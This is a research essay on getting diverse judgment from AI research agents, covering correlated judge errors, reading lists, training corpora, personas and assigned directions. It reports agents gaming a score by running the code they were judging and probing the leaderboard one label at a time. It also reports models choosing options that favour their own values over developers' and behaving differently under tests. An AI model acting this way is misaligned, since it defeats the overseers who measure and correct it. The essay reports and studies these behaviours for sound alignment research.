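Most of the models in these three studies are old by late 2026 standards. Kim and colleagues used models including Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Davey and colleagues used models from families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested much newer ones. Each model saw two answers to a prompt and had to pick the one that the reference label marked as better. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy. Their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. When Hossain and colleagues added three Gemini models, errors correlated at 0.42 between judges from different companies and at 0.40 among the Gemini models.

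Wrong labels could explain some of this, because every judge that answers such an item correctly gets marked wrong. Suppose that 5% of the labels were wrong, and that three judges with independent errors scored 92%. Their measured errors would still correlate at about 0.56. The true share may be much lower. Hossain and colleagues flipped labels at random and saw little change, but they used ten weaker judges, which made so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels hardly mattered. The labels matter less for diversity of judgment, because the models return the same verdict whether they are all right or all wrong. The labels bear on whether that sameness is harmful.

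In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) also found little benefit from switching model families. Among 15 models, errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families on a mix of easier tests, and at 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder one. In a larger pool of 67 models from 21 providers, every model missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs. With so few problems the estimate is rough, but when no model gives the right answer, no method of choosing among their answers can produce it. Models whose errors have a modest average correlation can still all miss the same questions, so an organiser should count unanimous errors as well as measure correlations.

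Other results are more encouraging. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while eight other models correlated at 0.90 on average. However, Claude and Gemini also deviated least from what the tasks asked. Small deviations may be mostly noise, which correlates weakly however much two models have in common. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, the errors of single estimates correlated at 0.91 within one model and 0.59 between models. Thirty answers from one model were therefore equivalent to 1.1 independent answers, and thirty answers from different models to 1.65, which is a small gain for thirty models.

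The evidence closest to research verdicts comes from *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 graded the quality of the same 900 machine-learning ideas. Agreement between their scores was only 0.20, where 1 would be perfect. Much of the disagreement arose because some models graded more harshly than others. Adjusting for this raised agreement to 0.55, but the models still ranked many ideas differently. Three PhD students who rated 20 ideas didn't agree closely either, with an average rank correlation of 0.50.

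So models from different companies may disagree about research more than their results on questions with known answers suggest. Or each grader may be inconsistent with itself. Grading every idea several times would show which explanation is right. A second company's model is cheap enough to try in either case, but the organiser should choose it by comparing the models' errors, because the company's name predicts little about them.

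### Different reading for one model

Wang and colleagues' main experiment tested how a model's research ideas change when it reads different papers. They used five methods to select recent papers on each of 15 machine-learning topics. For each topic, they used each method to assemble ten sets of eight papers, and the model generated five ideas from the titles and abstracts in each set. For comparison, the same model generated 50 ideas from each topic alone. Ten models with downloadable weights produced 45,000 ideas in all.

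The main results come from four models released in 2025. Ideas based on the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less varied than ideas generated without any papers. When Wang and colleagues pooled ideas based on different sets of papers, four of the five methods of choosing the sets gave 10.2% to 18.1% more variety than no reading. The fifth method, which followed chains of citations, gave no gain, probably because its ten sets were more alike than those of any other method. An organiser who starts every agent with the same survey of the field may therefore get a narrower programme than one who gives them nothing to read.

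The gain in variety from reading different papers has shrunk as models have improved. The 2026 versions of the same four model families produced more varied ideas without any papers, and on average reading different papers left their ideas slightly less varied than reading none. Closed models gave mixed results. With the best selection method for each, variety rose by 25% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 27% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The loss of variety from reading the same papers was more consistent. It appeared in all three closed models and reached 17% to 25% in the 2026 open models when they reasoned before answering.

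Wang and colleagues also removed one paper at a time and measured how much this changed the model's predictions of its own text. One or two of the eight papers dominated 79.3% of the ideas. Even after shuffling, the first paper on the list accounted for 22% to 35% of the measured influence, when an equal share would be 12.5%. One dissenting paper near the end of a mainstream reading list may therefore have little effect. Researchers can easily rotate the order or put the dissenting paper first in some runs.

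The selection method that produced the most varied ideas drew on the most-cited papers for each topic. Ideas can therefore vary widely while staying within the literature that a field already accepts. Heterodox positions will enter only if someone selects papers for the positions they take. One agent might read mainly work on the theory of agency, including its objections to current experiments, and another mainly work on AI-assisted oversight. People who hold each view are best placed to choose the papers for it.

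Wang and colleagues measured variety by the distance between embeddings, and they warn that differently worded ideas may share a scientific approach. They collected proposals rather than verdicts, so their results don't show whether reading changes verdicts. An organiser could find out by running the fresh-copy test with a reading list in place of the role instruction.

### What a training corpus can change

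A reading list is tiny compared with the text a model has already learned from. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford point out that modern models are all closely related because they learned from the web, directly or through the output of other models. This could explain why switching to another company's model helps so little. Hossain and colleagues found weak evidence that later training isn't the cause. When they trained three small models further with one common method, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

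*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how a training corpus affects a model. It compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. One was trained on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words) of ordinary text. For another, the researchers filtered out discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus roughly 1% of synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations in one case and well in the other.

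The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two options each. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. The figure was 31% when the training text had no discussion of AI, 51% when it had extra bad examples, and 9% when it had extra good ones. On scenarios that had no synthetic documents written for them, the good examples still reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, while the bad examples had no effect.

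These differences partly survived after all four models went through the same training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model then chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, and the model that had read good examples chose it 9% of the time. But the model that had read extra bad examples was now less misaligned than the ordinary one. So anyone who hopes to instil a research view through the corpus can't assume that later training will preserve even the direction of the effect.

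Each full run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip widely used to train AI. Tice and colleagues also tested a method that needs less compute, in which they trained a finished base model on a further billion tokens, half of them synthetic. After assistant training, this model chose misaligned options 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had read good examples throughout. If chip time scales with the number of tokens, the extra stage took only about 40 hours on an H100. Adding good examples lowered the average score on seven capability tests from 49% to between 45% and 47%.

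None of this shows that a corpus can change research opinions. The scenarios tested what an AI assistant would do, and the synthetic documents described AIs facing such choices. A model can learn this behaviour by learning what an AI assistant's character is like, but it has to weigh evidence to judge whether interpretability will work on stronger systems. A model that has read a thousand essays arguing that interpretability will fail may repeat the conclusion without being able to defend it or recognise the result that would refute it. Tice and colleagues' models were also too weak to use tools or carry out long tasks, so they couldn't have served as AI researchers.

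Some heterodox positions hold that advanced AI will probably deceive its overseers, and their literature often describes AIs doing so. Training an AI researcher on more of that literature might make it less trustworthy. The evidence is mixed. Training on ordinary discussion of AI raised the rate of misaligned choices, but extra bad examples added little to it, and their effect even reversed after later training. Anyone who trains such a model should test its conduct as well as its opinions.

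### Models that have read only old texts

Several groups have trained models only on text from before a particular date. Nobody built these models for alignment research, but they show what a restricted corpus can do and what its drawbacks are. *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) used only texts from 1800 to 1875. The resulting model described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung", fitting an unfamiliar thing into the concepts it had.

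Prompting is a poor substitute for this kind of ignorance. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to act as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later events. Similarly, a model doing alignment research would probably keep much of the prevailing view of alignment even if told to ignore it.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on 54 billion tokens, and compares it with other models on standard tests. One of the tests, ARC, consists of school science questions on which random guessing would score about 25%.

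| Model | Training text | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1800–1875 | 1.22 billion | 30.3% | 22.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | up to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | up to 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Even the best of the historical models did much worse than a modern model less than a third of its size. That comparison exaggerates how much restricting a corpus weakens a model, because the modern model was also trained on far more text. Levine and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training a model on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation as for talkie. Talkie did worse on average, but leaving out questions that made no sense from the standpoint of 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the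 two models were similar on core language and number tasks. Given a few examples of Python, talkie could only write one-line programs or make small changes to the examples.

Bad scans probably explain some of the remaining gap. In Levine and colleagues' tests, training on old books transcribed by conventional software gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. A model trained on everything modern except the alignment literature would have neither problem, and Tice and colleagues' filtered model lost only about one point on the capability tests. Most of the cost of such a model would be computing time.

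Excluding a body of ideas completely is difficult. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, despite its cutoff at the end of 1930. Arguments about alignment turn up in news reports, novels and podcast transcripts, and a filter would miss some of them. Later training can also reintroduce ideas. Levine and colleagues used Claude to grade talkie's answers, and after this stage a smaller version of talkie answered in lists. Luo and colleagues avoided this by building their model's example answers almost entirely from words in the old source passages. If researchers train several models on different literatures and then use the same modern model to grade them all, they may remove the differences they set out to create.

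Models with later cutoffs would suit Greenblatt's proposal to replay past disputes. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on old Polish texts, lists the ChronoGPT series, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, so a model trained on nothing written after 2018 already exists. But Luo and colleagues note that the largest models in such yearly series have 4 billion parameters, which is too small for a demanding argument about how future AI will behave.

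### An experiment on the alignment literature

To test whether a corpus can produce diversity of judgment, researchers could train models that differ only in the alignment literature they are trained on. The first would be trained on all of that literature in its usual proportions, the second mostly on the work of one minority agenda, such as theoretical research on agency, the third mostly on the prevailing experimental work, and the fourth on none of it. The researchers would also train the first model again from a different random start, to measure how much two models differ by chance. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources for such a repeat run. Finally, the researchers would put the minority agenda's texts in the first model's prompt, to see whether training on those texts adds anything beyond prompting with them.

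Every model would then predict the results of alignment experiments that nobody has published yet, so that the researchers could compare errors. Each would also choose five of 20 proposed experiments to run. Two sets of five picked at random would share 1.25 experiments on average. Suppose the two ordinary models share four choices, while an ordinary model and the one trained on the minority agenda share two. If the pattern held over repeated batches, the corpus would have changed what gets tested. If both pairs shared four, the corpus would not have had that effect, even if the models gave different-sounding reasons for their choices.

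The two measures could diverge. A model might choose different experiments from the other models but predict the same results as they do. It would add little as a judge, but it could still get neglected experiments run, and these might produce evidence that none of the models predicted.

A useful version of this experiment would need models strong enough to do research. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model ten times the size of Tice and colleagues', trained on ten times the text, would take about two million H100-hours, and five would take ten million. It makes sense to start by further training a copy of a strong existing model on each literature, which would take a tiny fraction of that compute. If the resulting models chose different experiments, nobody would need to train from scratch to show that texts can have this effect.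 If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because the existing model would already have been trained on the prevailing view.

A minority agenda may also have too little text to train on. Tice and colleagues used about 2,800 synthetic documents for each scenario, and a small agenda may have only a few hundred papers and posts. A language model could restate them in thousands of ways, but it might remove whatever sets the agenda apart, so people who hold the view would have to check samples before training began.

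An easier first step would be to compare which questions talkie and its modern twin get wrong. Levine and colleagues compared how many questions the two got right, and anyone can now compare their errors because both models are in talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If the errors were about as correlated as those of two ordinary models, that would suggest that changing the corpus adds too little independence to justify the cost. A low correlation would be encouraging, unless it came merely from talkie's ignorance of the modern world.

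### How much capability to give up for independence

Independence can compensate for some loss of ability, and for two estimates it is possible to work out how much. Suppose that a strong model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and a weaker model's have a standard deviation of s, that neither has a constant bias, and that their errors correlate at r. The plain average of their estimates has an error variance of (1 + s² + 2rs)/4. This is below the strong model's own variance of 1 only if

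s² + 2rs < 3

When the two models' errors have a correlation of r = 0.77, adding the weaker model with equal weight helps only if its errors are less than about 13% larger than the strong model's. At r = 0.2, they can be up to 54% larger. Someone who knows the sizes of the errors and their correlation can do better by giving the weaker model less weight. Including it then helps as long as r is below 1/s, where s is the size of its errors relative to the strong model's. At r = 0.2, even a model with errors four times as large would help a little. But the error sizes and their correlation are hardest to estimate for the disputed questions on which independence matters most.

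Hossain and colleagues' panels show the same trade-off. Adding five weak models to six strong ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On RewardBench, where the strong models were much more accurate, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On pairs of answers labelled for safety, where the strong models had almost no lead, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the same three. These differences come to about seven pairs out of 400 and ten out of 300, so they are weak evidence, but they fit the expectation that independence helps more where stronger models aren't much better. Whether stronger models are better at judging disputed alignment agendas is unknown.

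Accuracy matters less if the weaker model's job is to suggest ideas. A model trained on an unusual corpus could propose experiments and objections, and a stronger model could work out the details and run the tests. This could be useful even if only one proposal in fifty were worth testing, as long as the other 49 were easy to discard. But if the stronger model decides which to discard, it will tend to reject ideas that its own training taught it to dismiss, so some proposals need to be tested without its approval.

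## Giving AI researchers different directions and standpoints

An organiser can also keep the same model and reading list and vary only the instructions. These can assign an AI researcher a direction, meaning a family of methods to explore, such as interpretability. They can also assign a standpoint, meaning a view of the problem to reason from, for example that tests on today's models reveal little about stronger ones. Either takes a few sentences to write. There is some experimental support for assigning directions and weaker evidence for assigning standpoints. Minority views probably need standpoints more, though, because rival camps in alignment often disagree about what the problem is as well as about methods.

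### Nine copies of Claude on one problem

The best-known test of giving AI researchers different directions comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in which Anthropic compared automated alignment researchers with two people. The automated researchers worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model has to learn a task from a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for people who will one day supervise AI more capable than themselves.

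The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. In the main task they judged which of two chatbot answers people prefer. A student that copies its teacher faithfully also learns its mistakes, so the aim is to find a training method that gets more out of the labels than the teacher put in. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

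PGR = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

Each term is an accuracy. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a student that reaches 75% using only the teacher's labels has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Each copy had its own workspace, shared findings and code with the others, and could submit predictions for scoring without limit.

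Each copy also had its own starting direction, which the researchers kept deliberately vague, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). They suggested interpretability tools to one agent and reweighting the training data to another, and left the rest to the agents. A second team of nine got no directions. Its members quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although their PGR was still almost triple the human PGR, or a little below 0.69.

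The agents also succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. One method, which the researchers call "alien", selected training examples partly by checking whether similar examples had the same label, and scored 0.75. This is a good reason to assign unpopular directions, because a manager who backed only those that seemed promising would have missed these results.

### How the undirected agents' ideas collapsed

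Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every proposed idea into one of eleven families of methods, such as distillation, data filtering and methods that use the model's internals. At each step they calculated the entropy of the distribution of families across the agents still working. The directed agents stayed spread across the families, while the undirected agents soon concentrated on a few, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

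Some of that spread came from the advice itself, since an agent that follows advice to use interpretability tools will start in the family for model internals. It is more informative that the agents stayed apart while reading one another's results. But Claude both proposed the ideas and sorted them, which may have hidden some unusual ones. Each condition also had only one team of nine. The reported uncertainty comes from resampling the agents within a team, so it doesn't measure how differently another team might have behaved.

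During development, Wen and colleagues also tried giving the agents specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance, but this worked much worse. Claude's list leaned heavily towards self-training, as the undirected agents had, and extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate only partly corrected it. Many of the ideas sounded principled but failed in practice, and agents that had committed to them wasted computing power they could have redirected after the first bad results.

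A vague direction lets an agent drop a bad idea without dropping the whole approach. Wen and colleagues make a similar point about automatic search rules that select ideas only by their scores. If training becomes unstable, such a rule may eliminate the entire direction, whereas an agent can read the logs, fix the settings and try again. This matters more for minority directions, because nobody else is likely to retry them.

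Vagueness may not be the whole explanation. Claude wrote the specific ideas, while the researchers supplied the vague directions, so a list of specific ideas from people with different views might have done better. Wen and colleagues also made the comparison in development runs and didn't repeat it at full scale. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) found that slightly more specific directions, which narrowed the topic without revealing the problem or the method, helped agents reconstruct the ideas behind human papers. The two results are compatible if the best assignment narrows the topic and leaves the idea open.

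An agent given a good direction may still not do what the direction's human supporters would do. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared agents' proposals with human papers from 2026. The proposals covered the directions people were pursuing but matched almost none of the human approaches or research plans. An agent given the direction "theory of agency" could therefore produce plenty of work in that area without addressing the questions its theorists care about.

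### Limits of the experiment

Anthropic deliberately chose a problem with a single objective score, and most alignment problems don't have one. Research on many minority agendas, especially conceptual ones, would produce nothing that the scoring server could score.

The methods also transferred unevenly. The best one achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second best achieved 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. At production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4, one of the top methods improved performance by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that this was because their way of reading the model's preferences was too simple.

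The agents also tried to game the score. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Others changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to work out the correct label. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this, but they detected and disqualified these entries. Gaming is a particular problem when agents are assigned research directions, because an agent that finds a trick can abandon its direction while its score rises.

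### A follow-up on ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a larger experiment that did test diversity, with less encouraging results. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to train a small model. They shared a literature survey, a forum and a leaderboard.

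This worked well for improving scores. Experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, although the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. In a separate run, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65%, close to the released model's 72%. Automated methods can therefore help at production scale, even though the earlier attempt failed.

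But on most failures the agents converged on one training method, usually the one that dominates the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the agents did switch methods once another scored better, but a research agenda without a score can't displace the default this way.

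Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tested directly whether different starting points help. In their work on jailbreaks, seven teams got no human idea, seven got one idea shared by all five agents, and seven got a different idea for each agent. The three kinds of team scored similarly, with the unguided teams slightly ahead. Different ideas did make the search broader at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits (equivalent to about 3.7 equally common families of methods), compared with 1.5 bits (about 2.8 families) for a shared idea. This advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy when ten of the last eleven methods belong to one family.

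The wording of the assignment may explain some of this. It told each agent to implement the human idea faithfully, then improve it, and then switch to a different mechanism if it wanted to and that mechanism clearly won. The agents could also see on a leaderboard which method was ahead, and they started from complete proposals, whereas the earlier agents started from vague directions. The problem itself may also have mattered, since each method had only about 30 minutes of training on one chip, which rules out some approaches. Nobody has tested these explanations separately. With seven teams of each kind, the negative result on scores is better supported than the earlier positive one.

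An organiser can therefore still justify assigned directions as a way to get unpopular approaches tried, which neither experiment undermines, but shouldn't promise better scores. In the August teams, the agent was supposed to implement every human idea faithfully before leaving it, and a minority agenda often doesn't get even a faithful implementation.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tried a filter that let agents train only methods rated surprising by a judge, Claude Sonnet 5. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, while the human ideas averaged 36 and 41. Benchmark scores were as good or better, but in open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the new method was much safer for power seeking and worse for sycophancy. A filter like this gets agents away from their default without anyone naming a direction. But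 it selects for ideas far from existing work, so it would reject a minority proposal that was published ten years ago but never tested.

### Personas

Most attempts to give a model a standpoint use a persona, an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines a setup in which agents with roles such as "The Skeptic" and "The Interdisciplinarian" discuss a topic for several rounds. An editor or the whole group then turns the discussion into one proposal.

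Personas could plausibly make AI researchers' ideas more varied. People's ideas differ partly because they know different things, but copies of one model share the same knowledge. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that personas could make up for this by leading each copy to draw on a different part of that knowledge. It also warns that a persona may tie each agent to a single perspective and so make it more fixated. *Multi-Persona Debate System for Automated Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (2026) cites earlier work in which pairing experts from different disciplines widened the range of ideas.

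Two experiments from September 2026 are less favourable. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 small models, mostly on questions with known answers. The researchers wrote 50 extreme personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans. For each model, they set up debates in eleven teams of three, ranging from nearly identical personas to very different ones. Compared with debate without personas, the teams with nearly identical personas scored 4.3 percentage points lower on school mathematics, 4.2 lower on academic questions and 7.3 lower on common-sense questions. The most varied teams recovered part of the loss.

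More varied personas did not produce more varied verdicts. Within each model, the variety of a team's personas had an average rank correlation of −0.01 with how often its members disagreed in the first round, before they saw one another's answers. This is the most direct evidence on whether personas change judgments, and it is discouraging. But a persona such as a koan-speaking Zen master doesn't imply any particular view on a school mathematics problem. A detailed position on alignment, given to a much stronger model, might change its verdicts on alignment proposals.

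Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, looked at what happens as agents exchange answers. Five copies of a small model each wrote a response, revised it twice after reading the others', and then had the same model pick the best. Nguyen and colleagues repeated this and measured how varied the winning responses were, using an effective number that runs from 1 to 5. For scientific ideas they found:

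| Arrangement | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 2.54 | 2.69 |
| Debate without personas | 2.47 | 2.44 |
| Debate with domain personas | 2.58 | 2.70 |
| Debate with cognitive lenses and distant peers | 3.04 | 3.51 |

Agents given domain personas, such as scientist or lawyer, differed more at the start but converged about as fast as agents without personas, and their final answers were hardly more varied than those of a single agent. A cognitive lens is an instruction on how to process information, for instance by logical analysis or by analogy, that is repeated in the prompt every round. Agents with lenses converged more slowly. Showing each agent only the two answers least like its own slowed convergence even more.

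Some of this gain may be only in wording, because an agent with an emotional lens will write differently from one with an analytical lens. But human judges found the lens-and-peers outputs more varied than those from ordinary debate for 35 of 40 prompts. The tasks were creative, so the result doesn't show that agents with lenses would reach different verdicts on research. It does suggest that a standpoint should describe a way of reasoning rather than a profession, and that the standpoint should be repeated.

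### Simulating named researchers

A standpoint can also come from a real person. Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research*, suggests choosing "the brightest intellects from every ideological walk", training agents to predict what those people would do, and letting the agents research and debate for a long time. Clymer argues that if the simulations are faithful, relying on them would be at least as good as relying on the people. This could help minority views, because a simulated dissenter could work around the clock and answer objections that the real person has no time for.

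Researchers have already built something similar on a small scale. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes an automated robot navigation project that consults a model of one researcher's taste whenever it has to choose a direction. The paper argues that without outside direction, such systems tend to settle into making small refinements to whatever currently works best.

Faithful simulations of researchers are hard to produce. One commenter on Clymer's proposal replied that if training generalised well enough to produce them, alignment would already be more or less solved, and that long tasks were still hard to train on without frequent feedback. Another pointed out that bad AI research can look very much like good research. Faithfulness is even harder to achieve and to check when the simulated researcher is a dissenter with few publications. A model could easily learn that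 person's vocabulary and favourite examples but fill the gaps with the majority's judgment, and most readers wouldn't notice.

A dissenting researcher could test whether a simulation of them captures their judgment or only their style. The researcher privately picks five of 20 proposed experiments, then the simulation and the same model without the persona each pick five. If the simulation matches four of the researcher's choices and the model without the persona matches one, the simulation has captured some of the researcher's judgment. If both match two, it has probably captured only the style. Like the earlier tests, this one needs several batches of new experiments.

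Clymer's plan could also lose minority views, even perfectly simulated ones, because its agents form a "parliament" that gives developers a combined answer.

### Spreading ideas without personas

Simpler methods may make ideas as varied as personas do. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for slogans, short stories and unusual uses of everyday objects. In one method, the model first named five broad directions, and the researchers then divided 150 responses equally among them. In another, they told the model to make each response stand out from others it might give to the same task.

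The second instruction alone raised the average distance between responses by 0.04 to 0.06, depending on the model, and used about 10% more tokens. Together, the two methods raised it by 0.13 to 0.25. With GPT-5.4, the combination used 1.6 times as many tokens as ordinary generation. Having the model write responses and then rewrite each one to differ from two others used 3.7 times as many and produced about the same variety. Quality stayed about the same on automatic measures.

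These results seem to conflict with Wen and colleagues' experience, in which Claude's own list of ideas was lopsided. This may be because Ibrahim and colleagues gave each direction an equal share, regardless of how often the model would have chosen it unprompted. Equal shares can't help a direction that the model never names, though, so someone has to add heterodox positions to the list. These distances, too, are weak evidence about verdicts.

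Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) found in *Fork-and-Flush* that research agents on long runs tend to stay near one region of possible solutions. Their method periodically splits an agent into several copies that keep its files but start with an empty conversation, then continues from the copy with the highest score. On 13 tasks, this beat a single run by 66% and the best of several independent runs by 44% with the same computing power. A fresh conversation could also help an alignment research agent move away from an approach it is stuck on, but continuing only from the highest-scoring copy would eliminate a slow-starting direction at the first comparison.

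*AIM* (2026) keeps an explicit pool of ideas and allocates effort among the directions. In its theoretical analysis, broad coverage helps most when only a few of many plausible directions are good. Alignment may well be like that, though nobody knows. Because the system favours directions it estimates to be promising, a minority direction would probably need a guaranteed share of the effort.

### One question as three directions and three standpoints

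Suppose researchers want to know whether a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested. The current model takes harmful actions in 4% of obvious tests and 10% of disguised ones.

| Assignment | Experiment the agent might choose first |
|---|---|
| Direction: interpretability | Find the internal signal for "this is a test", suppress it and see whether behaviour gets worse |
| Direction: test design | Remove more clues from the scenarios and see whether behaviour gets worse |
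| Direction: training data | Remove discussion of AI testing from the training text and see whether the gap shrinks |
| Standpoint: what works on today's models will mostly carry over | Compare several cheap ways of disguising tests and adopt the best |
| Standpoint: a capable enough model will see through any test | Run the same tests on a series of stronger models, including one trained to hide |
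| Standpoint: models have habits and no hidden plans | Change the formatting or the names in the scenarios and see whether that shifts behaviour as much |

Researchers following the three directions use different tools, but they all take the six-point gap as a sign that the model recognises tests and would count a smaller gap as progress. Researchers with different standpoints interpret the gap itself differently. If new formatting alone also moves the rate by six points, the gap may have nothing to do with recognising tests, and the results from all three directions will need another explanation. If the gap falls to zero on the next model, researchers with the first standpoint would see this as good news. Those with the second would also expect the gap to reach zero, but because the stronger model recognises the disguised tests as well.

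Any of these three agents could use a probe or a disguised scenario, whatever its standpoint. An organiser with nine agents can therefore assign one to each combination of direction and standpoint, then ask all nine to predict the result of the formatting experiment. If the predictions differ mainly between standpoints, the standpoints are affecting the agents' judgment. If all nine predictions are the same, the assignments have changed only the agents' plans. Clear differences between predictions still have to pass the fresh-copy test.

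### Writing assignments and noticing when they lapse

No experiment has tested a complete procedure for writing assignments. The following one draws on the results above.

1. Ask someone who holds the minority view to write or correct the standpoint. It should state what the view takes the problem to be, what it predicts and what evidence would change its mind. An instruction to be sceptical isn't enough, and neither is a job title.
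2. Write each direction in a sentence or two. Narrow the topic, but don't name the experiment. If the agents' proposals keep missing what supporters of the view care about, narrow it a little more.
3. Give every assignment a minimum budget, such as 20 experiments or a fixed number of hours, and don't let the agent switch before it has used this up. An agent that wants to leave afterwards should explain why the direction failed and what it did to fix it.
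4. Repeat the assignment whenever the agent starts a new session or reads other agents' work.
5. Record the agent's predictions before its first experiment.
6. Leave one or two agents without an assignment. They show what the model would do anyway, and they may find something that nobody thought to assign.

An agent has probably abandoned its assigned direction if its last ten proposals belong to the most popular family of methods, especially if the switch followed a change at the top of the leaderboard. An agent may also keep the name of its direction without following it. For example, an agent assigned to interpretability might propose "interpretability-guided self-training", in which a probe selects a few examples and the rest is ordinary self-training. Rerunning the method without the probe would show whether the probe contributes anything.

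An agent's predictions show better than its proposals whether it still holds its assigned standpoint. Suppose an agent first gave a detector a 30% chance of working on the next model, while agents with no assigned standpoint said 80%. If it now says 75% and can't point to a result or argument that changed its estimate, it has lost the standpoint, even if every report still opens with a warning about stronger models. If it can point to one, it may have learned something. The organiser can check by showing the same evidence to a fresh copy with the original standpoint. If the copy's estimate also rises, the change was probably reasonable. If it stays near 30%, the first agent may have drifted towards its peers, and the fresh copy should take over the assignment.

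## Assigning critics: devil's advocates, steelmen and red teams

Besides giving researchers different assignments, an organiser can appoint someone to argue with them. This takes almost no effort with AI, because a model will write objections to any proposal within a minute. People often use "devil's advocate", "steelman" and "red team" loosely for this work, but each should produce something different.

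Suppose a team wants to use a probe to catch a model lying. A devil's advocate must raise objections, whether or not they believe them. They might object that the probe was trained on lies that researchers told the model to tell, so it may miss lies that the model tells without being told to. Someone writing a steelman must make the best case for a view the team rejected, in a form its defenders would accept. That could be the case for giving up on lie detection and changing the training so that lying is never rewarded. A red team must demonstrate a fault, such as 40 lies that the probe missed, and provide the code that produced them so that anyone can repeat the test.

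Minority views probably gain most from steelmen. A team can respond to a devil's advocate's objections, or to the faults a red team finds, by repairing its own plan without helping the rival view. Critics can even harm minority views. If every proposal has to get past a devil's advocate, the unpopular ones will suffer most because they have few defenders. An organiser should therefore assign critics to the prevailing plan at least as often as to its rivals.

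### Role-play and real dissent in human groups

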